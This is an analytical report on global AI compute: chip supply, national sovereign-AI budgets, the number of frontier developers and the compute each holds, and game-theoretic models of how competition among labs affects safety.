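Huawei's output in 2027 will be another test. If it falls once the foreign HBM runs out and strong Chinese models keep appearing on schedule, their developers are probably getting compute elsewhere. Stricter rules on foreign clouds would be a better test. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses compute without something like a requirement that cloud companies identify their customers. If such a rule cut Chinese labs off from rented Nvidia chips and they stayed about as close to the frontier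 for a year or two, that would mean domestic chips matter much more than they now seem to.

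## What limits national frontier projects besides chip prices

Chinese developers can turn to Huawei if they lose access to Nvidia, but most other governments that want their own AI depend on American accelerators. These governments have far less to spend than OpenAI or Anthropic, so cheaper chips ought to help them a great deal, though how much depends on what they are trying to build.

### Three aims called sovereign AI

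Governments use "sovereign AI" for at least three aims. The first is owning data centers, which lets a country run AI at home under its own laws, whoever made the model. The second is a national model, trained by local developers, usually to work well in the country's language and public services. The third is a frontier model, which has to match the best models American companies sell and keep up as those models improve.

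A country can have some of what a national frontier project needs without the rest. The United Arab Emirates is building a huge data center campus with American partners, and South Korean teams train good national models on about a thousand rented chips each. Britain is home to Google DeepMind, whose Gemini models are among the strongest in the world, but Google owns the company and the models.

South Korea's national model project shows how hard it is to keep up with frontier models. It began in June 2025 with the goal of reaching at least 95% of the performance of the leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The leading models then improved so fast, especially with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026, that officials admitted the landscape had changed. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over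 sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University, who said the project was originally meant to produce a frontier model, but "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". The government now plans a separate frontier project and wants the older one to concentrate on models for industry and public services.

### What governments have planned

In July 2026 the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced accelerators. The EU is offering €10 billion ($11.4 billion) and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). Most of this money is still uncertain, as the EU and its members have committed only about €1 billion (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*).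 The Commission wants the sites running by mid-2028 (Stan, 2026, *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație*, in Romanian).

Even the full €30 billion (about $34 billion) looks too small for the plan. Bernstein estimates that a finished 72-chip rack costs $5.9 million, so 100,000 chips would cost about $8.2 billion. The $34 billion would therefore buy only about 60,000 chips per site, or about 76,000 if Nvidia halved its chip price.

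South Korea's frontier project is smaller but more definite. The government has set aside 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) to invest in it from 2027, and participating companies have to match the money. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 0.8 trillion for training data. That is about $285,000 per GPU, roughly three and a half times the cost per chip in Bernstein's estimate. Vera Rubin chips are newer and memory has become much more expensive, but the figure probably also covers something else, such as several years of operation.

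If one Vera Rubin GPU did the work of ten H100s, the Korean cluster would equal 100,000 H100s, about 6% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. It could complete a 10^26-operation training run in several weeks, but that would leave little compute for experiments. The government's goal is also modest for a "frontier" project. It wants to compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models, which are some months behind the best closed ones.

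The Gulf states have concentrated on data centers. In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with one gigawatt. G42, the UAE's national AI company, leads the project with American partners. The UAE has since had to change the plan because of the war with Iran. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that six people told Reuters the government was rethinking where and how to build. Stan (2026) reports in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that it now wants a network of smaller, hardened sites instead of one ten-square-mile campus.

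India and Britain have spent less. India's cabinet approved a five-year AI program in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion), and in 2025 the government promised the startup Sarvam 4,096 H100s for six months to train a national model. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a public research computer in Bristol that opened in 2025.

| | Money | Chips | Power | Best-known models |
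|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | €10 billion public, €20 billion hoped for from investors | At least 100,000 at each of seven sites | About 200 megawatts per site with GB300-class chips | Mistral's |
| South Korea | $3.5 billion public, to be matched by companies | 10,000 | Tens of megawatts | Motif 3, and models from Upstage, SK Telecom and LG |
| United Arab Emirates | About $30 billion | Roughly half a million GB300-class chips per gigawatt | 1 gigawatt, then 5 | Falcon |
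| India | $1.25 billion over five years | More than 38,000 by late 2025, shared among many users | Spread over several providers | Sarvam's |
| United Kingdom | £225 million for Isambard-AI | 5,448 | About 5 megawatts | None from a public program |

South Korea gives the best idea of how far these countries are from the frontier. In August 2026, Motif 3, from the startup Motif, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of general ability. It ranked tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*), so the best models from Europe, the Gulf, India and Britain's own companies scored lower. The other three Korean teams scored 37, 35 and 31 (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

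### A national budget at a leading lab's scale

Anthropic's compute cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year. If a government tried to match that by building its own data centers at Bernstein's prices, and its running costs matched Epoch AI's estimate, chips would make up about half of the yearly cost of compute. That half is the part cheaper chips could reduce. This calculation spreads the cost of chips, servers and network over five years and the cost of buildings and power equipment over fifteen. Chips are a smaller share of the upfront cost, but they wear out or become obsolete much sooner than buildings do.

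Compute made up about 70% of Anthropic's spending in 2025, so staff, data and everything else would add about $17 billion.

| Yearly cost | Today's chip price | Half the chip price |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Other servers and network | $7 billion | $7 billion |
| Buildings and power equipment | $7 billion | $7 billion |
| Electricity and other running costs | $6 billion | $6 billion |
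| Staff, data and everything else | $17 billion | $17 billion |
| Total | $57 billion | $47 billion |

Halving the chip price cuts the total by a little under a fifth. The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026) puts South Korea's national budget at $621 billion, so the project would take 9% of all government spending at today's chip prices and nearly 8% at half those prices. Neither share is politically likely. If the project's cost then grew 3.5-fold a year, as it does for frontier training runs, it would be back at $57 billion in under two months.

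This budget includes the compute Anthropic uses to serve customers, which a government could leave to others. Serving took about 27% of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, so research alone would cost about $29 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, or $22 billion with cheaper chips. Those are still very large sums for a project with no income.

For South Korea's actual project, the saving depends on how much of the 3.9 trillion won goes to chips. If all of it does, halving chip prices would cut the project's cost by 41%. If only 42% does, as in Bernstein's estimate for a finished data center, the cost would fall by about 17%, from $3.5 billion to $2.9 billion.

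### The limits that remain

The ranking below is a judgment about what would stop each of the three best-documented programs from training a frontier model, where 1 is the tightest limit.

| Limit | European Union | South Korea | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital every year | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Electricity and grid connection | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Paying users | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Researchers | 4 | 3 | 2 |
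| US permission to import chips | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Training data | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Capital is the first limit for Europe and South Korea because both have budgeted for one large purchase, while a frontier developer has to buy a new and larger set of chips every year. South Korea has an unusual source of money in the Future Fund, which the budget that parliament passed on December 2 creates from the extra tax the semiconductor industry is paying. The government first proposed 162 trillion won for the fund, while the opposition wanted to repay debt instead. Even if all 162 trillion won went to AI, it would cover less than two and a half years of a $50 billion compute bill like OpenAI's in 2026. The fund also depends on the memory boom that makes accelerators expensive, so if cheaper memory lowered chip prices, South Korea would also collect less tax to spend on chips.

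The frontier project is still vague. When an opposition member of parliament asked in October who had approved it, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replied that it was at the idea stage and that some meetings had no finished minutes, according to *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"* (서, 2026).

Electricity matters most where a government wants several large sites. Power in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China, according to a Commission report. A site with 100,000 GB300-class chips would use about 1.7 terawatt-hours a year. That would cost about $100 million at an illustrative American price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a European site would pay $100 million to $200 million more a year. Halving the chip price would save the site about $350 million a year, but the extra power cost would offset 30% to 60% of that saving. Getting a grid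 connection may be harder than paying for the power.

Supplying enough power is a problem even in the Gulf, where energy is cheap. At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). Under the budget's assumptions, a government that spent $40 billion a year on compute would need about 6 gigawatts, more than the whole planned campus. Cheaper chips would not reduce that need. If anything, the government would spend the savings on more chips and need more power.

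Researchers are scarce everywhere, and government money has gone mostly to hardware. The South Korean science ministry's 2027 budget proposal allocated 3.85 trillion won to GPUs and 25 billion won ($19 million) to a program to develop frontier AI talent, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. Companies in the Korean project would pay most salaries themselves, but they would compete for researchers with American labs that have far more money. Britain already has many of the researchers who could build a frontier model, but they work for Google.

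Training data is a smaller limit, but lower chip prices don't ease it. At roughly $590 per million tokens, the 0.8 trillion won in the Korean project would buy about a trillion tokens of high-quality data. Meituan pretrained LongCat-2.0 on more than 35 trillion tokens, so the purchase would supplement ordinary web text rather than replace it.

A lack of paying users is a more serious limit, because Anthropic and OpenAI finance most of their growth from paying users. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026) reports that after parliament passed the budget, South Korean companies and academics said the government had to create early demand for Korean AI. The government has started to do so with a 250-billion-won ($185 million) program that will give the public free chatbots and agents built on Korean models. The ministry expects the budget to support 10 million daily users, or about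 $19 a year for each, which suggests light use. The program is also a cost to the state rather than income for the developers.

Users may not stay with a national model if a better one is available. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public institutions to choose a Korean frontier model over the national model if the frontier project succeeds. By the same logic, they would choose an American model if the project fails. In its report, the Commission likewise expects European businesses and public authorities to keep relying on American AI providers.

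US permission has been the tightest limit in the Gulf. After years of requests, the UAE got US clearance to buy advanced chips in large numbers in July 2026, after it had helped the American military campaign in the Middle East, according to *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (ServerNews, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The United States can also withdraw permission it grants in return for military help. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) describes how heavily the UAE and Saudi Arabia have bet on Nvidia and how the turmoil at the company in November threatened their plans. *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026) presents the same turmoil and uncertain US policy as a chance for Gulf technology companies.

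A more competitive chip market would not do much to loosen the limit set by US export controls. Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Cerebras are all American companies under the same export rules, so a buyer that Washington turns down can't go to a rival. Huawei is the main alternative, and it sells very few chips outside China.

### Good models without a frontier budget

One reason for optimism is that a good national model has become cheap. South Korea's government pays about 40 billion won ($30 million) to rent 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for one team for six months, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*. At 30% utilization, those chips could do about 10^25 operations in 16-bit precision in six months, roughly as many as Meituan or Huawei used for the pretraining runs described earlier.

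Government selection criteria can also limit national frontier projects, and Motif is the best example. South Korea's science ministry describes Motif as a company with a small research staff. Each team in the national project had about 768 government-supported B200s in the first half of 2026, though Motif may have used other chips too. Critics suspected that some of the Korean teams had tuned their models to the benchmarks, but Artificial Analysis checked at the ministry's request and found no evidence of systematic memorization. The government still dropped Motif from the project because its model rated lower for usability and practical applications. A country that wants useful models at home can reasonably make that choice, but it is poorly suited to pursuing the frontier.

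Open-weight models make the national aim easier still, since a developer can start from a strong free base. Grogan argues that a government holding a model's weights has more control than one that buys access, because a vendor can withdraw its model, change its policy or go bankrupt. This is a good argument about using AI. Grogan's other argument, that large-scale pretraining no longer decides who reaches the frontier, is weaker. The main example is GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. But OpenAI's total spending on compute has kept rising steeply, and it went into experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers. Building on open weights also leaves a country dependent on the mostly Chinese companies that publish the best models.

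For these national models, chip prices are no longer the main obstacle. If chip rents fell by a quarter, a government would save only about $7 million per team every six months, and it could not afford a frontier-scale budget at either price. Cheaper chips would matter most to plans between these two scales, such as the EU's sites and South Korea's frontier project, whose budgets would buy noticeably more chips at a lower price.

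Countries could also pool their money. The largest joint attempt under way is the gigafactory plan, which combines EU funds, member-state contributions and private investment. But the plan divides this money among as many as seven sites, while frontier training needs many chips in one place. If Europe spent the whole €30 billion on a single site, it could buy about 400,000 GB300-class chips, equivalent to around a million H100s. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. A single European developer with use of the whole site would have been a serious competitor at that time.

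But the site would open in 2028, when a million H100-equivalents will be a much smaller share of what the leaders have. If OpenAI's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which quarterly chip sales have grown, it would have about 17 million H100-equivalents by mid-2028. Newer chips mean €30 billion will buy more compute in 2028 than it does now, but the leaders will buy the same chips. The member states would also have to agree on one location and one developer, and then pay for the next set of chips a year or two later, none of which the current call for bids requires.

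South Korea is trying to pool resources within one country. Jie (2026), in *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI*, reports that companies outside the current competition will be able to bid for the frontier funding. The government is considering a jointly owned company for the country's leading AI developers, after the teams in the national project said they would need to combine resources to compete at the frontier. A joint company would avoid splitting chips among rivals, which the national project did when it began with five teams, but it would also put several companies that compete for the same customers in charge of one model.

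## How many frontier developers there are and how far apart they stand

South Korea's planned frontier developer would join a small group, though how small depends on the definition. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses "frontier developer" both for the labs with the most compute and for labs that compete with them using much less, such as the leading Chinese ones. The table therefore gives two counts. The capability count includes developers that have publicly released a model at least as good as the best public model of six months earlier. The compute count includes developers with at least a third as much compute as the developer with the most. The compute threshold is relative because the leaders' compute roughly quadruples each year, so almost every developer would soon meet a fixed one.

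| Date | By capability | By compute |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1: OpenAI | At least 2: OpenAI and Google |
| End of 2024 | 3 to 6: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and by some tests xAI, Meta and DeepSeek | 4: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta |
| End of 2025 | 4: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI | 5: the same four and Meta |
| December 2026 | 4 or 5: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot, and perhaps Meta | Probably 4: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta |

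These counts are rough, especially the early ones. At the end of 2023, GPT-4 was nine months old and no other developer had released its equal. The 2024 count is a judgment based on the tests available then. The 2025 threshold is 147.3 on Epoch AI's capability index, the score of the best model six months earlier, OpenAI's o3. xAI's Grok 4 cleared it by less than 0.2 points. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai each missed it by less than three points, or about two and a half months of progress, so a slightly looser definition would have doubled the count from four to eight.

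Moonshot holds its place in 2026 by an equally narrow margin. Its Kimi K3 ranked behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one general index in July, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, so Moonshot will lose that place within days unless it has a better model.

Meta left the group of frontier developers and may have returned. At the end of 2025 it had plenty of compute but no model near the top. In April 2026 its Muse Spark scored about as well as OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models had two months earlier. xAI, now part of SpaceX, has moved away from the frontier. SpaceX rents GPUs to Anthropic, including the whole Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half the compute xAI was using in December 2025. Meta may also start selling some of its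 compute.

Of the six developers that have joined OpenAI at the frontier at some point, only Google and Anthropic relied mainly on non-Nvidia chips. Competing chips have therefore helped widen the frontier, but most entrants reached it using Nvidia's.

### Compute used by each lab

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the compute the five largest US developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025.

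| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The ranges are wide because the evidence is indirect. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that OpenAI disclosed its power capacity, which Epoch converts to chips using Nvidia's sales mix. Anthropic's figure starts from a memo in which OpenAI, a rival, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. For DeepMind and Meta, it is hard to estimate how much of the parent company's compute goes to the AI lab. DeepMind could have had more compute than OpenAI or only slightly more than half as much.

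A year earlier, DeepMind had about 420,000 H100-equivalents, OpenAI 386,000 and Anthropic 209,000. Anthropic's compute therefore grew almost sixfold in 2025, the fastest of the three.

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Outside forecasts put each of them at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. For OpenAI that would mean about 7 million H100-equivalents, if its compute quadruples again as Epoch expects. A developer would then need a third of that, about 2.3 million, to qualify by compute. SpaceX was aiming for around 1.4 million at Colossus 2 and rents out part of it, so SpaceXAI probably no longer qualifies.

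### When two labs use most of the world's compute

The five labs had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five labs used 38% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and they used close to half. Epoch AI concludes that they probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller AI developers, companies running open-weight models, and uses such as recommending posts and advertisements.

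That leaves the largest labs room to grow faster than the world's supply of chips, but only for a few years. Epoch AI illustrates this with two leaders, roughly OpenAI and Anthropic, that start with 20% of the world's compute. Theirs quadruples each year while the world's triples, so they grow a third faster than the total. After *t* years their share is

20% × (4/3)^t

That is 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five, which Epoch rounds to about 80%.

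If the two leaders split the 84% equally, each would have 42% of the world's compute, and a third developer would need 14% to count as a frontier developer by compute. The remaining 16% would leave room for at most one more. This would be true even if chips were cheap and came from many suppliers, because it depends only on who can pay for them.

The result depends heavily on the growth rates. If the world's total grew only 2.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's latest rate for chip sales, and the leaders still quadrupled theirs, they would reach 80% in about three years. If the leaders only tripled theirs, they would take more than seven years.

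Revenue will probably decide which is closer. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* explains that a slowdown is natural to expect because companies run out of easy growth as they approach the size of the world's largest firms. The leaders also could not grow faster than chip production once they used most of the world's compute. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year.

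### Months between the leaders and everyone else

The leading closed labs are very close together. Google and OpenAI traded the top score on Epoch AI's index several times between November 2025 and March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. At the index's usual pace of 14 points a year, that two-point gap is less than two months of progress. Epoch's range for GPT-5.5 is about ten points wide, so even the order of the top two is uncertain.

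In July, before Gemini 4 ended Google's slump, SemiAnalysis called the market a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic and thought Meta could pass Google within six months, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026).

The gap between closed and open-weight models is larger and harder to measure. The main estimates come from Epoch AI and two government testing bodies, the US CAISI (2026) and the UK AISI.

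| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight and closed models, general ability | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best US models | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and the US model it matched | 6 months overall, 4 on cyber tasks |
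| UK AISI, July 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with models about two months old, while CAISI, which also used tests that aren't public, put it level with one that was eight months old. Across 17 tests, *How far behind are open models* found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably the better guide.

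scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that "months behind" also has two meanings. It usually means how long ago the leaders reached the follower's present level. It can also mean how long the follower will need to reach the leaders' present level, which is a forecast. Epoch AI's May estimate shows that months are an inconsistent measure. It gives the average gap as four months or 8 points, but the closed labs took eight and a half months to gain about 8 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

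SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that the gap widens and narrows in cycles. A leading lab pulls ahead with an advance, such as models that reason at length before answering. Other labs then work out how it was done and close the gap until the next advance.

Kimi K3 seemed to be the end of such a cycle. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best US models. It gained full control of the target in none of 41 software-exploitation tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. So Moonshot may have been weeks behind at some kinds of coding and many months behind at hacking.

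### Staying close with a tenth of the compute

These gaps are surprisingly small given the difference in compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If compute were all that mattered, and frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute would be about 17 months behind. Under the same assumptions, a lab six months behind would have a little under half the leaders' compute.

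*Keeping up with the GPTs* considers how labs with less compute can keep up with the leaders. They are unlikely to invent better methods faster, because testing ideas takes compute and the leaders pay researchers more. Copying published or leaked methods helps, but the leaders copy too. Training on the outputs of the leaders' models, often called distillation, probably helps most. It might cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 roughly fits this. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with about an eleventh of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 estimate is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months later.

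Distillation depends on access to leading models, which their developers can restrict. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. Later that month, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing a crackdown on distillation, export controls and immature domestic chips.

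### Three ways the chip supply could grow

In the first case, AMD and other rivals to Nvidia sell plenty of good chips to anyone. Cheaper racks would bring 37% more compute, equal to a little over two months of growth in frontier training runs. That could move a developer that is eight months behind inside the six-month line, provided the leaders didn't get the same saving. But the developers nearest the line are Chinese, and US export rules keep both AMD's and Nvidia's best chips from them.

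A more competitive chip market would probably add at most one frontier developer and leave the leaders as far apart as they are now, though more developers would reach last year's frontier. The best evidence that chips from a rival to Nvidia can help at the frontier is that AMD's made up about a fifth of the compute Meta owned at the end of 2025, although Meta was already rich.

If Google and Amazon instead kept their custom chips to themselves, the frontier would narrow. About half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, measured by power, was probably Amazon's Trainium2. Without it, Anthropic would have had around 650,000 H100-equivalents, barely enough to count as a frontier developer by compute. Without Google's TPUs as well, it would almost certainly have had too little. It could have tried to rent Nvidia chips, but at a higher price and in competition with everyone else. Google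 had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents running, so if it had given them all to DeepMind, DeepMind would have had twice as much compute as OpenAI.

The evidence is mostly against this for now, because both companies are selling more of their chips to outsiders. That could change if the chips became more valuable to their own labs than the revenue from selling them, and the criticism of Google's sales to Anthropic is an early sign of that pressure.

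Exports of Chinese chips would change little at the frontier for several years, because Huawei makes so few. If it exported a quarter of its 2026 output, foreign buyers would get about 220,000 H100-equivalents, an eighth of what OpenAI had a year ago, and Chinese labs would lose the same amount. The US lead over China would, if anything, grow. For similar reasons, *Keeping up with the GPTs* says the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, though its longer-run forecast is much less certain.

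Most buyers would probably use these chips to run models that Chinese companies release for free, rather than train their own. The House Homeland Security Committee describes those releases as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on China. But if Chinese factories eventually made enough high-bandwidth memory, governments that Washington refuses could buy accelerators in large numbers. This is the most likely of the three changes to give a third country a frontier developer, though that country would still need money, researchers and power.

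## What a wider chip market does to racing and to control over computing power

Competition among chipmakers might add one frontier developer to the four or five that exist today. The others would then have another rival, and perhaps another reason to cut corners on safety. If Nvidia lost its dominance, governments that hope to limit dangerous AI by controlling who gets computing power would also have to deal with more chip designers.

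### How a race makes teams cut corners

Many studies of AI races build on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of *n* teams draws a capability *c* at random between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

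A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI wins and works, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The variable *e* measures hostility between teams, so at *e* = 0 they don't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any capability, not even its own, so they all choose the same *s*. A team that lowers *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *e·s* more than letting a rival win, so the gain is ε·e·s/μ. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway, or ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the two are equal:

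s = μ/(e·n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, two teams take no risks. Three teams choose *s* = 2/3, so the chance of a disaster rises from zero to one in three.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with *e* = 0.5. At μ = 1, dropping every precaution can make up for any difference in capability. At μ = 4, it can make up for a difference of at most a quarter of the capability range.

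| Range of capability | What teams know | 2 teams | 3 teams | 4 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1 | Nothing | 0% | 33% | 50% | 60% |
| μ = 1 | Their own capability | 56% | 63% | 68% | 72% |
| μ = 1 | Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 61% | 67% |
| μ = 4 | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| μ = 4 | Their own capability | 4.7% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| μ = 4 | Everyone's capability | 12% | 17% | 22% | 27% |

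Adding a team usually raises the risk, but a third team lowers it when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Teams then take risks only if they drew a low capability. With two teams, the winner takes a risk only if both drew less than 1.5, which happens 14% of the time. With three, all of them have to draw less than 2, which happens 12.5% of the time, and the risks the winner takes in those cases are smaller on average. If the teams are more hostile, a third team raises the risk, from 8% to 11% at *e* = 1.

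Cheaper chips could also raise the risk without adding a team. When every team knows the others' capabilities, which public test scores roughly reveal, the winner's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. A chip market that moved the second team closer to the first would therefore make the first less careful. This effect is probably small, because cheaper chips would leave the leaders about as far apart as they are now.

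### What happens when compute gets cheaper

In the 2013 model, capability is a matter of luck, so chip prices don't affect it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) adds chip prices. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Performance *p* grows with the compute spent on it raised to the power β. Safety is the odds that a developer doesn't cause a disaster. It grows with the compute spent on it raised to the power α, divided by *p* to the power θ, because a more capable system may be harder to make safe.

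If a developer multiplies all its compute by *k* and keeps the same split, its safety is multiplied by k^(α − θβ). Cheaper compute therefore makes identical developers less safe only if θ is greater than α/β, meaning that systems get harder to make safe fast enough as they improve.

The price cuts that competition might bring would have a modest effect on the odds of avoiding a disaster. A rival to Nvidia with a 50% margin would give developers about 37% more compute for the same money. With α = β = 0.5, that would raise each developer's odds of avoiding a disaster by about 8% if θ is 0.5, and lower them by about 8% if θ is 1.5. Odds of 9 to 1 would become about 9.7 to 1 or 8.3 to 1. As Jensen and colleagues note, there is far less evidence on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

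They also find that a discount for a single developer often makes the race more dangerous at first. It reliably improves safety only when it is so large that rivals practically can't compete, which leaves the favored developer free to spend on precautions. Google's cost advantage from its own chips has not shut out Anthropic or OpenAI. If the frontier narrowed because cloud companies kept their chips to themselves, the remaining developers could therefore still be in a dangerous race.

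*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) separates the number of firms from the resources each has. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but whether it raises the risk of catastrophe depends on the size of the market. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources can make development safer when there are few firms. Cheaper chips would then be fairly harmless if they went to existing labs, and more worrying if they drew in new ones.

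*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* quantifies the effect of more labs entering the race. Its main example assumes that three labs racing at full speed have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe.

| Number of labs | Share of compute spent on making models more capable | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95%, the maximum allowed | 81% |

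In this example, a fifth lab makes no difference because four are already going as fast as they can. This assumes that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab adds its own danger instead, the total risk keeps rising up to five labs. The percentages are inputs to a scenario rather than estimates of real risk.

A lab that falls behind may also take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) linked unsafe choices in a simplified laboratory race to a player's position and to what the opponent did. This is weak evidence about companies whose mistakes harm others, because the analysis was exploratory and a risk could harm only the player who took it. Competition can also slow firms down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a firm may delay a release to learn from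 its rivals' experience.

### Slowing down together

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says that competitive pressure keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier AI development as a whole. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX supported the idea.

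Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when teams know nothing about each other's capabilities, which seems to be a reason against openness between labs. But teams in their model choose once and can't react. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each of two firms can see when the other stops. When the danger is high enough, a firm that stops knows that its rival will notice and stop too. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. A firm that suspects its rival will never stop also has little reason to stop first.

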